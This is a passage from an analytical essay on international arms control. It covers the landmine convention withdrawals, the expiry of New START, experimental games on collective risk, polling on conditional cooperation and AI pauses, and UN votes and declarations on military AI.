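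The Senate also limited how much foreigners could learn. It prohibited inspectors from taking chemical samples out of the country for analysis, and a law passed in 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. These conditions are a small-scale example of the transparency-security tradeoff in Coe and Vaynman's model. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

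Trade penalties have not persuaded every state. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, a concern that access to imported chemicals does not address. Syria joined in 2013, but after the United States threatened air strikes in response to a sarin attack near Damascus. The penalties seem to work best on states that have industries to protect and no strong wish for the weapon.

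### The landmine convention

The United States and the Soviet Union (or later Russia) joined all four of these treaties, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines.

Governments first discussed mines in talks that worked by consensus, so any military power could block a ban. In May 1996 those talks produced only new restrictions. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other delegations at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them to return and sign a complete ban by the end of 1997. Austria, Belgium, Norway and South Africa were among the governments that helped organise the negotiations, which took place outside the UN's usual disarmament forum and allowed a two-thirds majority to decide disputes.

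The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that six organisations founded in 1992, supplied evidence and public pressure, publicising the farmers and children who had lost limbs years after a war ended. The International Committee of the Red Cross addressed the military argument for mines by commissioning a study of 26 conflicts, which concluded that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. A government that accepted both the humanitarian and the military case against mines had a reason to ban them whatever its neighbours did.

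In 1994 the United States had called for the eventual elimination of antipersonnel mines, but it wanted exceptions for Korea, where mines help defend the border with the North, and for mines that protect anti-tank weapons. The other governments refused, and Clinton announced on 17 September 1997 that he would not sign the treaty. In December, 122 states signed it. China, India, Pakistan and Russia also did not sign.

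The organisers refused exceptions, which made the rule clear but lost them some of the most important producers. They expected the ban to stigmatise mines even among states that had not joined. Campaigners have since taken the same approach to autonomous weapons. Britain and France, both nuclear powers, signed after elections in the spring of 1997 brought in governments more sympathetic to a ban. This supports the simplest explanation, that some governments join because they believe in a treaty. It is also consistent with acculturation, because so many European governments changed position within a few months.

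### The states that left the landmine convention

Five European members have since left. All of them border Russia, its ally Belarus, or both.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
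| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted their armed forces to have more freedom to defend NATO's eastern border, and said they would continue to protect civilians under other rules. Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later. All five parliaments approved withdrawal by large majorities, so domestic enforcement did little to keep these governments in the treaty.

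No other member had broken its promise to the five states, and Russia was already outside the convention when they joined. Their estimate of the danger changed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, in which Russian forces made heavy use of mines. A government's willingness to accept a duty can therefore depend heavily on a rival, even when the duty is legally independent of what other states do.

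This dependence differs from the tit-for-tat of the repeated game. The five states left because they thought mines had become more useful, not to punish Russia or bring it into the treaty. But a common threat does not determine every government's choice, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the convention a withdrawal by a state at war does not take effect until the war ends. The drafters wanted the ban to hold when governments would most want to escape it. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the convention, although the text contains no provision for suspension. The rule therefore did not stop Ukraine from setting the treaty aside, and its neighbours could leave because they were still at peace.

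### The expiry of New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, depended more directly on a rival. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and could inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year. The two countries extended the treaty by five years in 2021.

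Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine prevented their return. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, though it said it would keep to the numerical limits. On 22 September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries continue to observe those limits informally for a year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the U.S. government never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

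New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reported that this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century. Because the treaty had a fixed term, neither president had to publicly withdraw from it.

The American reasons concerned both Russia and China. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and accused Russia of gross violations, as DW (2026) reported. The next day his undersecretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, complained that New START had left out shorter-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons, of which Russia has more. He called this an "intolerable disadvantage". He also wanted a new agreement to address the rapid growth of China's arsenal. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, replied that his country would not negotiate at this stage and that the two largest nuclear powers had to make cuts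 first.

China's build-up shows how a treaty between two rivals can lose its value even if both obey it. Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* argues that this problem helped end the INF Treaty, which left China free to build the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. But adding China to the talks could make agreement harder, because terms acceptable to two of the three may be unacceptable to the third (Egel and Vaynman, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, 2021).

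The United States and Russia did not need China's consent to keep the New START limits for a while. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American team that negotiated the treaty, supported another year of restraint in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026). According to Liang, she also warned a Senate committee that Russia could quickly get ahead in adding warheads to its existing missiles if the United States ignored Putin's offer and began to expand its own forces.

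On 11 February, after the treaty had ended, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would continue to observe the limits only as long as the United States did. This is close to conditional cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but neither side has inspectors to check the other's compliance.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the three countries have belonged to a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010, without tangible results. The association campaigns for arms control and was likely to be disappointed, but it is right that the leaders agreed no limits and opened no negotiations.

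A rival's conduct seems to matter most when a government still values the weapon. The United States kept its ban on biological weapons despite large-scale Soviet violations. Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine ban because they wanted mines again, although no other party to it had wronged them.

### The argument that arms control must fail

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025), David Trachtenberg gives reasons to expect other treaties to end as New START did. He is a former Pentagon official and vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control. He argues that treaties can bring real security only to parties that want similar things. In his view, the United States wants to preserve the existing international order, while Russia and China want to replace it and are building up their forces to do so. He concludes that they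 will refuse any limit that matters, or accept one only to gain an edge.

He borrows a paradox from the strategist Colin Gray, who said that arms control works best when states need it least. The United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain or France, but has no reason to seek one. It does have reason to seek limits with a hostile state, but the hostility prevents an agreement. A later publication from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) applies the same idea to timing, arguing that political relations improve first and arms control follows.

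Trachtenberg's main historical example is the 1972 ABM Treaty. American officials, he writes, believed Moscow shared their faith in mutual vulnerability and would build fewer missiles if neither side had defences. Instead, the largest growth in Soviet missiles capable of destroying American forces came after 1972. He adds that the Soviet Union repeatedly broke its agreements while the United States tended to keep its own, and that Russia's record is hardly better. He favours continuing to talk to both rivals, but not negotiating on the assumption that a deal is possible.

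The memos that Maurer cites contradict part of this history. Laird and Packard wanted to restrain the Soviet Union in a field where Congress was restraining the Pentagon, and they did not share a faith in mutual vulnerability. The Soviet build-up shows that the treaty did not produce the wider moderation its other supporters had hoped for, but it cannot show what Moscow would have built if it had also needed to overwhelm American defences.

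Four years before Trachtenberg, Egel and Vaynman disputed the link between good relations and agreements. Rivals have reached deals in calm periods, such as SALT I in 1972, but they negotiated the INF Treaty amid severe tension. Egel and Vaynman argue that rivals do not need to trust each other as long as each sees a benefit in cooperating. The test ban gives this argument some support, since it followed the Cuban missile crisis. But relations had begun to improve by the time leaders signed the test ban in 1963 and the INF Treaty in 1987, so a defender of Gray's paradox could cite both treaties as evidence.

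Their evidence on cheating is stronger. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and violated SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. The United States still negotiated the INF Treaty and began work on the first START agreement before the two sides dealt with the violations in 1989. An agreement may also help a party that suspects the other of cheating. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly over one another's territory. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance since at least 2010, but the flights gave it important information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014.

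The Biological Weapons Convention would have been a better example for Trachtenberg's argument than the ABM Treaty, because it had no inspectors and one party ran a huge secret weapons programme in violation of it. But it supports a narrower conclusion, that a treaty without monitoring cannot restrain a state that wants the weapon.

Trachtenberg's general argument also depends on a claim he does not prove, that Russia and China prefer an unlimited arms race to any limit the United States could accept. Without that claim he cannot rule out a deal, because two states with opposed aims can both gain from a limit if each prefers mutual restraint to a race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Putin's offer to prolong the New START limits is some evidence against the claim, although the offer would also have preserved Russia's lead in tactical weapons. China's refusal to negotiate is more consistent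 with the claim.

*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* agrees with Trachtenberg that the United States, Russia and China are more inclined to compete for military advantage than to limit weapons. But it recommends that they begin with overtures, in words and actions, to test one another's intentions, which Trachtenberg thinks are already clear.

### Political upheaval as an opening

Jane Vaynman, who with Coe explained why inspections can defeat an agreement, argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that rivals are more likely to agree on arms control when political volatility in one country makes others less sure what it will do. Volatility here means events that could alter foreign policy, such as a change of leader, a new cabinet or public unrest.

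Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival can lead a government to seek an arms control agreement, although political scientists usually expect uncertainty to make cooperation harder. The effect depends on what the government believed beforehand. If it was confident that the rival would hold back, it may have relied on an informal understanding, and new doubts lead it to hedge with a written agreement and light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. A government that was confident its rival would cheat had no reason to negotiate. Once it doubts that the rival will cheat, a deal becomes worth the risk, but only with intensive monitoring.

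Suppose, for illustration, that informal restraint is worth 2 if the rival is honest and −4 if it cheats, while no restraint is worth 0. Monitoring is itself a burden but limits the damage from cheating, so light monitoring changes the values of restraint to 1.7 and −2.3, and heavy monitoring changes them to 1.2 and −1. The table gives the expected value of each choice, with the best in bold.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | No restraint | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Heavy monitoring |
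|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | **1.40** | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.80 | **0.90** | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.00 | −0.30 | **0.10** |
| 90% | **0** | −3.40 | −1.90 | −0.78 |

If upheaval abroad raises the estimate from 10 to 20 percent, the state replaces its informal understanding with a lightly monitored agreement. If upheaval lowers the estimate from 90 to 50 percent, the state moves from no restraint to a heavily monitored agreement. It can make either change without believing that the rival has become friendly.

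Vaynman applies the second path to the INF Treaty. In late 1986, Soviet advisers wrote about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's midterm losses. On 10 September 1987, American officials argued in front of Reagan about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to keep to limits and how much verification to demand. The two countries signed the treaty that December, and Vaynman thinks their doubts probably helped bring it about.

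The American side of this account is better supported than the Soviet side. Vaynman concedes that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, and infers that leaders in Moscow must have wondered whether Reagan had changed course. By 1987, Gorbachev had also made real concessions, which gave Washington evidence that Soviet policy had changed, not just reason to be less certain about it.

Vaynman also tests the theory on about 225 agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She compares pairs of countries in volatile and stable periods, and looks at changes of leader or cabinet separately from demonstrations, riots and strikes. The comparison is useful because domestic politics can change quickly while military power and the difficulty of monitoring stay the same. But agreements are so rare that most upheavals will produce none, even if upheaval does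 make them more likely.

Upheaval can also end a treaty. Bush announced US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in his first year as president, and Trump took the United States out of the INF and Open Skies treaties in his first term. A government that signs with a volatile rival has to consider how long the agreement will last, though these exits do not contradict a theory about how agreements begin.

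New START is a difficult case for the theory. Trump's return to office in January 2025 gave Moscow new reasons to be unsure about American policy. Vaynman's account implies that rivals who expect cheating should want heavy monitoring at such a moment, but the offer Putin made eight months later covered only the numerical limits, and no agreement followed. A single failure cannot refute a claim about what happens on average, but it does show that a change of president does not guarantee an agreement.

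## Laboratory games, survey experiments and opinion polls

Laboratory games with students and survey experiments with the public show how people respond when the risk, the rules or the other side's conduct changes. Neither group makes treaties, but researchers can vary these conditions one at a time. Treaty records cannot show what a government would have done if the danger had been greater or a rival had refused to join.

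### Paying to prevent a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes a game in which a group must pay to avoid a loss that would affect every member. Six players each received 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 euros, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew in advance.

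Each player's equal share of the target is 20 euros. The table shows how much a player can expect to keep if everyone pays that share and if nobody pays.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Everyone pays 20 euros | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | Half |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | One in ten |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None |

When the chance of loss was 10 percent, paying was worth less on average than not paying, and the players acted accordingly. At 50 percent, paying and not paying were worth the same on average, and nearly every group missed the target. The 90 percent version is the most informative because half the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly, even though paying was worth five times as much on average as not paying.

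Those groups were playing a stag hunt. A player who expects the others to pay their share does best to pay too, since one missing share would leave the group short of the 120-euro target. But no player can reach the target alone, so anyone who expects the others to fall short does best to keep their money. Some players also hold back early in the hope that others will make up the difference, and a group can run out of rounds before that happens.

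The threshold for cooperation was 50 percent because an equal share of the target was half of each player's money. If that share had been 2 euros instead of 20, paying would have been worthwhile at any risk above 5 percent. A government that puts the danger from AI at 10 percent could therefore favour a precaution that requires little sacrifice and reject a pause that requires much more, without contradicting itself.

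Countries also differ in how much they have to lose. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version of the game in which the six players started with unequal sums, from 20 to 60 euros. The poorer players carried an unfair share of the effort.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

In Milinski's game, everyone knew that 120 euros would be enough. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know the amount needed. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, put them in groups of ten, and did not tell them that the game was about the climate.

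Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost 1 euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten members, including the buyer. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a further sum. The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding. Each student then decided, in a single round, how many chips to buy.

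Barrett and Dannenberg ran ten games under each of four sets of rules. In the simplest, the group needed 150 chips, and each member would lose 15 euros if it fell short. In the second, the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros. In the third, the loss was fixed at 15 euros, but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, and a spinning wheel determined it after everyone had contributed. In the fourth, the wheel determined both the loss and the number of chips needed.

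| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Total pledged | Total paid | Games in which the group avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players did not know how many chips were needed to avoid the loss. In 16 of the 20 games with an unknown threshold, the group contributed so few chips that the loss was certain, and in the other four the loss was at least 80 percent likely.

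The payoffs explain the difference. When everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips, a student who buys none while the others buy 15 each saves 6 euros but triggers the loss, and ends up almost 10 euros worse off. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional expensive chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The chip costs 1 euro and is worth 20 cents to its buyer, 15 from the lower risk and the usual 5, but it is worth 2 euros to the ten students together. The group would do best to buy all 200, but each member would rather leave the expensive chips to someone else, so uncertainty about the threshold turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

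Pledges were also less reliable when the threshold was unknown. With a known threshold, 98 percent of the students paid at least what they had pledged, and the two failures in the simplest version each came from one student who paid far less than promised. With an unknown threshold, about four in five students broke their pledges. Many later said they had chosen their proposals to get others to pay.

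Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, later varied the amount of uncertainty. Their theory predicts that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails when it is wide, and the students behaved as predicted. With the first experiment's payoffs, the dividing line is a range of about 16 chips. If the threshold lay somewhere between 143 and 157, for example, a student would still lose by contributing less. So fear of a danger could sustain an agreement even if scientists could not locate the danger exactly, but in this game they would need to come fairly close.

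According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups facing an unknown danger threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold, though often not enough to stay safe.

Frontier AI poses a similar problem, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before its makers lose control of it. Governments could write their own limit into a treaty, such as a cap on the computing power used in training. That would make cheating easier to define, but it would not recreate the game with a known threshold. In that game, a student who fell short brought on the disaster, whereas a state that slightly exceeded a negotiated cap would probably suffer no harm. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold for this reason, since one chosen by politicians would not be credible.

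They propose a separate penalty for countries that stay out. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries outside it. If the lost trade outweighs the gain from free-riding, each country wants to join as long as enough others do. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses trade rules in the same way.

These games leave out two features of an AI race. First, some governments think the danger may be imaginary. Even the smallest loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, 10 euros, was large enough to make paying worthwhile, so the result does not cover that case, which is closer to Milinski's 10 percent version. Second, a state that refuses to limit AI may hope to overtake the states that accept limits, whereas a student who refused to pay could gain only the money saved. Adding that temptation would hardly have helped the students who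 failed to cooperate.

### Whether the public wants others to go first

In a democracy, a leader who threatens to abandon restraint if a rival cheats needs voters who would support carrying out the threat. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, examined whether such voters exist. They began with a 2009 German Marshall Fund poll that asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their side should do as much as it could against climate change "even if others do less", or only as much as other countries did. On average, 79 percent chose the first option, from 61 percent in Turkey to 92 percent in Portugal.

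The World Bank asked people in 16 countries a similar pair of questions before the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009. It asked whether their country should limit its emissions if the others reached an agreement, and whether it would have a responsibility to act if they did not.

| | Act whatever others do | Never act | Act only if others do | Act only if others do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
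| China | 96% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| United States | 73% | 13% | 12% | 3% |
| Russia | 67% | 13% | 19% | 2% |
| Average of 16 countries | 86% | 4% | 8% | 3% |

The word "responsibility" may have nudged people towards a virtuous answer, but Tingley and Tomz reply that the Marshall Fund presented its two options evenly and got nearly the same result. They also checked whether people favoured action because they thought it would be free, and found that those who expected higher energy prices supported acting alone at least as often as those who did not. The Chinese figure needs more caution because people in an authoritarian state may give a pollster the answer they think the government wants.

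Tingley and Tomz then put more detailed questions to 708 American adults, recruited online and more left-leaning than the country as a whole. They asked what the United States should do if most other countries raised, held or cut their use of fossil fuels, and scored the answers from −100, for a large American increase, to 100, for a large cut. The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones. The average did not fall when other countries used more. Some respondents wanted the United States to match the increase, but about as many wanted it to compensate by cutting its own use.

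Only 23 percent of these Americans consistently wanted their country to move in the same direction as the others, while 55 percent gave the same answer in every case. This is evidence against explaining climate policy as a repeated game, because most of the public would not support the retaliation that is supposed to keep countries cooperating.

They were more willing to punish a polluter in other ways. Tingley and Tomz described a country that had broken its word and was burning far more fossil fuel. Half the respondents read that the country had only said it would cut its use, and the other half read that it had signed a treaty and promised the cut under international law.

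| What the United States should do | Country had only said it would cut | Country had signed a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise it publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade | 37% | 51% |
| Do nothing | 19% | 11% |
| Burn more fossil fuel itself | 3% | 2% |

The treaty raised support for cutting off trade by 14 percentage points (95 percent interval 7 to 21) and for public criticism by 11 points (4 to 19). Respondents did not have to pay higher prices as a result of their answers, so the absolute figures probably overstate their support for a trade war. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, because this was equally true of both.

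People still prefer agreements that others join. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States hypothetical climate agreements with different terms. Support rose when an agreement cost less, shared its costs fairly and included more countries. This is compatible with the other polls, because a person can prefer a broad agreement to a narrow one and still want their country to act if the broad one fails. In an experiment with about 3,000 people in each of China and the United States, news that other countries were failing to cut their emissions did not undermine support for the design of climate agreements.

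Foreign audiences seem to discount conditional offers. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten countries with large emissions. A government's pledge increased support for ambitious policy in other countries only if the pledge was unconditional. If people judge AI promises the same way, a government's offer to pause if everyone else does will win little support abroad.

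### When the other side is an enemy

Climate change is an easy case for unconditional restraint, because a country that burns more coal to punish a polluter also harms itself. But a state that rearms when its rival cheats usually makes itself safer. Tingley and Tomz leave arms control to future research and do not claim that their findings extend to weapons.

Chilton (2015), in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, tested experimentally whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war, and found qualified support for the view that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same. Chilton's poster *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law* describes the kind of scenario that respondents read in such experiments. American aircraft are bombing rebels who have attacked an ally's capital, and the rebels take shelter in civilian homes. Respondents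 receive different information before they learn whether the president continued the bombing, and then say whether they approve.

In later American experiments, support for treating prisoners of war humanely depended on how the enemy behaved. This dependence was strongest among people who believed that the United States was legally bound to treat prisoners well. They apparently understood the law as a reciprocal agreement, although it forbids mistreating prisoners in revenge.

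A legal commitment can also reduce public support for abuse even when no enemy is bound by it. Simmons's experiments in the United States and Colombia found this for the psychological abuse of detainees. *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace, 2013) used two national surveys of Americans and likewise found that international law reduced support for torture, most of all when the pressure to use it was greatest. Describing the rules as binding made little difference, while precise wording and enforcement by an outside body mattered more.

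Two differences in design may explain the apparent conflict between Wallace's result and the 14-point effect of a treaty in the climate experiment. Tingley and Tomz compared a country that "said" it would act with one that had signed a treaty and promised under international law, so the promise differed in solemnity as well as legal status. They also asked about punishing a foreign government, whereas Wallace asked what Americans should accept from their own. For AI agreements, Wallace's result suggests that a vague treaty may affect public opinion no more than a well-drafted declaration.

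Researchers have not settled how far these results reflect lasting beliefs. In a review for a February 2020 conference, Chilton and Linos still treated it as an open question whether international law changes people's preferences, and set out the limitations of existing research. Respondents in these experiments typically hear about a treaty from a neutral questionnaire. In a real dispute, they would also hear politicians say that the treaty did not apply or that the enemy had broken it first.

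### Polls on artificial intelligence

Most opinion data on AI limits come from polls about whether people are worried or want a pause, not whether they would support a treaty. Roussel and colleagues cite several of these polls to show that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | At least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction | 43% |
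| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% of Americans |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% of Americans |

They add that about 60 percent supported the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

These figures do not show a rise, because each poll asked a different question. Roussel and colleagues also write that the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the 64 percent, but that poll took place more than two years earlier and asked about a threat rather than a ban. Many people who think a technology threatens humanity may still want their own country to have it first.

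The 64 percent figure is the closest to a measure of support for a limit on AI, and it comes from an organisation that campaigns for a prohibition. The source does not make the figure wrong, but the question's wording matters a great deal, because few people would say that a company should build something before showing that it can be controlled. The question also sets a condition without saying who decides when it has been met, so a respondent could agree while believing that today's companies will meet it next year.

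None of these questions, as Roussel and colleagues report them, mentions China or any other rival. The answers therefore cannot show whether Americans would hold back alone, which matters most for the game models. The climate polls allow a rough illustration. Suppose that 21 percent of the 64 percent in support would do only as much as other countries, the same share as among the Marshall Fund's respondents. If a rival refused to stop, support would fall to about 51 percent. If the share were 39 percent, as in Turkey, support would fall from a clear majority to a minority of about 39 percent.

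Which of these is closer to the truth probably depends on how people picture the danger. People who see superintelligence as a disaster that no country could control may answer as most people do about the climate, while those who picture a Chinese weapon are more likely to answer as Americans did about prisoners of war. Both ideas appear in the public debate, and a government can encourage either. A pollster could separate them by asking one random group about a worldwide halt and asking another the same question after telling them that China had refused to take part. An equivalent poll in China would name the United States as the holdout.

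### From students and voters to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg think that their students behaved much as governments have. The countries that agreed to the Copenhagen Accord in 2009 adopted a limit of 2 degrees of warming, then made voluntary pledges that made it almost certain they would miss it. The students with an unknown threshold also proposed a high target, pledged less than it required and paid even less than they had pledged. The match is suggestive, but Barrett and Dannenberg designed the game after Copenhagen with the climate talks in mind, so it was not a prediction. Unlike the students, governments also have scientific advisers, can meet again after a failure and act for millions of people instead of risking a few euros of their own.

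The games are most useful as a check on the mathematics. Students who understood the rules and were paid for their choices responded to a change in incentives. If they hadn't, it would be hard to believe that the same change explains what states do. But being paid to avoid a loss they could calculate is very different from hearing experts disagree about whether a technology might be fatal.

Surveys are better evidence of what the public would let governments do than of what governments will do. In nine American polls between 2002 and 2013, about 80 percent of those with an opinion wanted the United States to cut its emissions whatever other countries did. But the Senate had resolved in 1997 that the country should not sign any climate agreement unless developing countries also accepted new commitments, and President George W. Bush later criticised the Kyoto Protocol for demanding too little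 of them. Tingley and Tomz suggest that interest groups may block what the public wants, or that leaders may delay to extract concessions from other countries.

A third possibility is that most voters hold these views weakly. Someone can sincerely favour acting alone on the climate and still vote on taxes or crime. If so, a large majority for halting superintelligence would leave a president free to sign a treaty but put little pressure on one who preferred to race to build it.

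## The record on military AI

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2023, governments have voted on these weapons at the United Nations, endorsed voluntary declarations on military AI and argued over whether to negotiate a treaty. Only a treaty could oblige a government to give up weapons it wants.

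Reports conflict on whether armies already use fully autonomous weapons. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, experts see no evidence that they do. Activists cited in WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* say armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts. Some of this disagreement is about definitions. A drone that a soldier steers until the last few seconds, and that then follows its target alone, may or may not count as autonomous.

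### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice. Its First Committee, which includes all UN members, approves a draft in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes about a month later. Attendance differs between the two votes, so the totals are not directly comparable. The table shows votes in favour, votes against and abstentions on the yearly resolution about autonomous weapons.

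| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | States voting against | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia (Assembly) | Yes |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia (Assembly) | Yes |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (Assembly) | No |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Pending in late November | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (committee) | No |

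Support was already close to its maximum in 2023, and the share of states in favour was between 90 and 93 percent in all seven votes. Human Rights Watch (2024), which co-founded the campaign for a treaty, took the 166 votes in favour in December 2024 as a sign of growing support. However, 17 more states took part in that vote than in the one a year earlier, and the share in favour fell from 91 to 90 percent.

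The sponsors' requests changed over the same period. In 2023 the Assembly requested a report from the Secretary-General, and in 2024 it arranged informal consultations in New York. In 2025 it called on governments to finish drafting the "elements" of an instrument in Geneva, with a view to future negotiations. The 2026 draft urges governments to negotiate rules.

The United States opposed a treaty throughout, although it voted yes twice and then no twice. The United States' *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) describes the existing law of war as a "robust and appropriate framework" for all weapons. In December 2021, under President Biden, American diplomats rejected a binding agreement and proposed a code of conduct, according to SpaceWar's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). In March 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right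 time" to begin negotiating a treaty. Human Rights Watch attributes the 2024 resolution's lack of a negotiating mandate to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States, which then voted for the resolution.

The change of president in January 2025 is a more likely cause of the change in the American vote than the wording of the 2025 resolution. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a treaty, calls the text a "modest approach" and regrets that it did not even arrange further consultations. The United States voted against it and, at the same session, also opposed a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which passed by 177 votes to 2.

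The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records two more votes on military AI that day. By 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on AI in the military domain. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, although the resolution would have committed them only to further discussion. A resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

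Several of Russia's neighbours were also wary. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons in December 2024. Of the six, only Poland abstained again a year later, and none voted against. The 2025 text did not include the 2024 plan for talks in New York, outside the Geneva forum where any state can block a decision, so that plan may have been their main objection.

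### Voluntary declarations

Governments have also endorsed four non-binding texts on good practice. Three came from a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started on responsible AI in the military domain. The United States issued the fourth by itself.

| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
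| Political declaration, issued February 2023 and revised that November | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 states attending | No | No |

The American political declaration contains ten measures covering all military uses of AI. Governments that endorse it say they will check that these systems are lawful, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, train users, and test the systems throughout their working lives. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. As Breaking Defense notes, American officials based these principles on existing Pentagon policies. The United States was therefore promising to do what it already did, which is the kind of commitment Downs and colleagues expect states to prefer.

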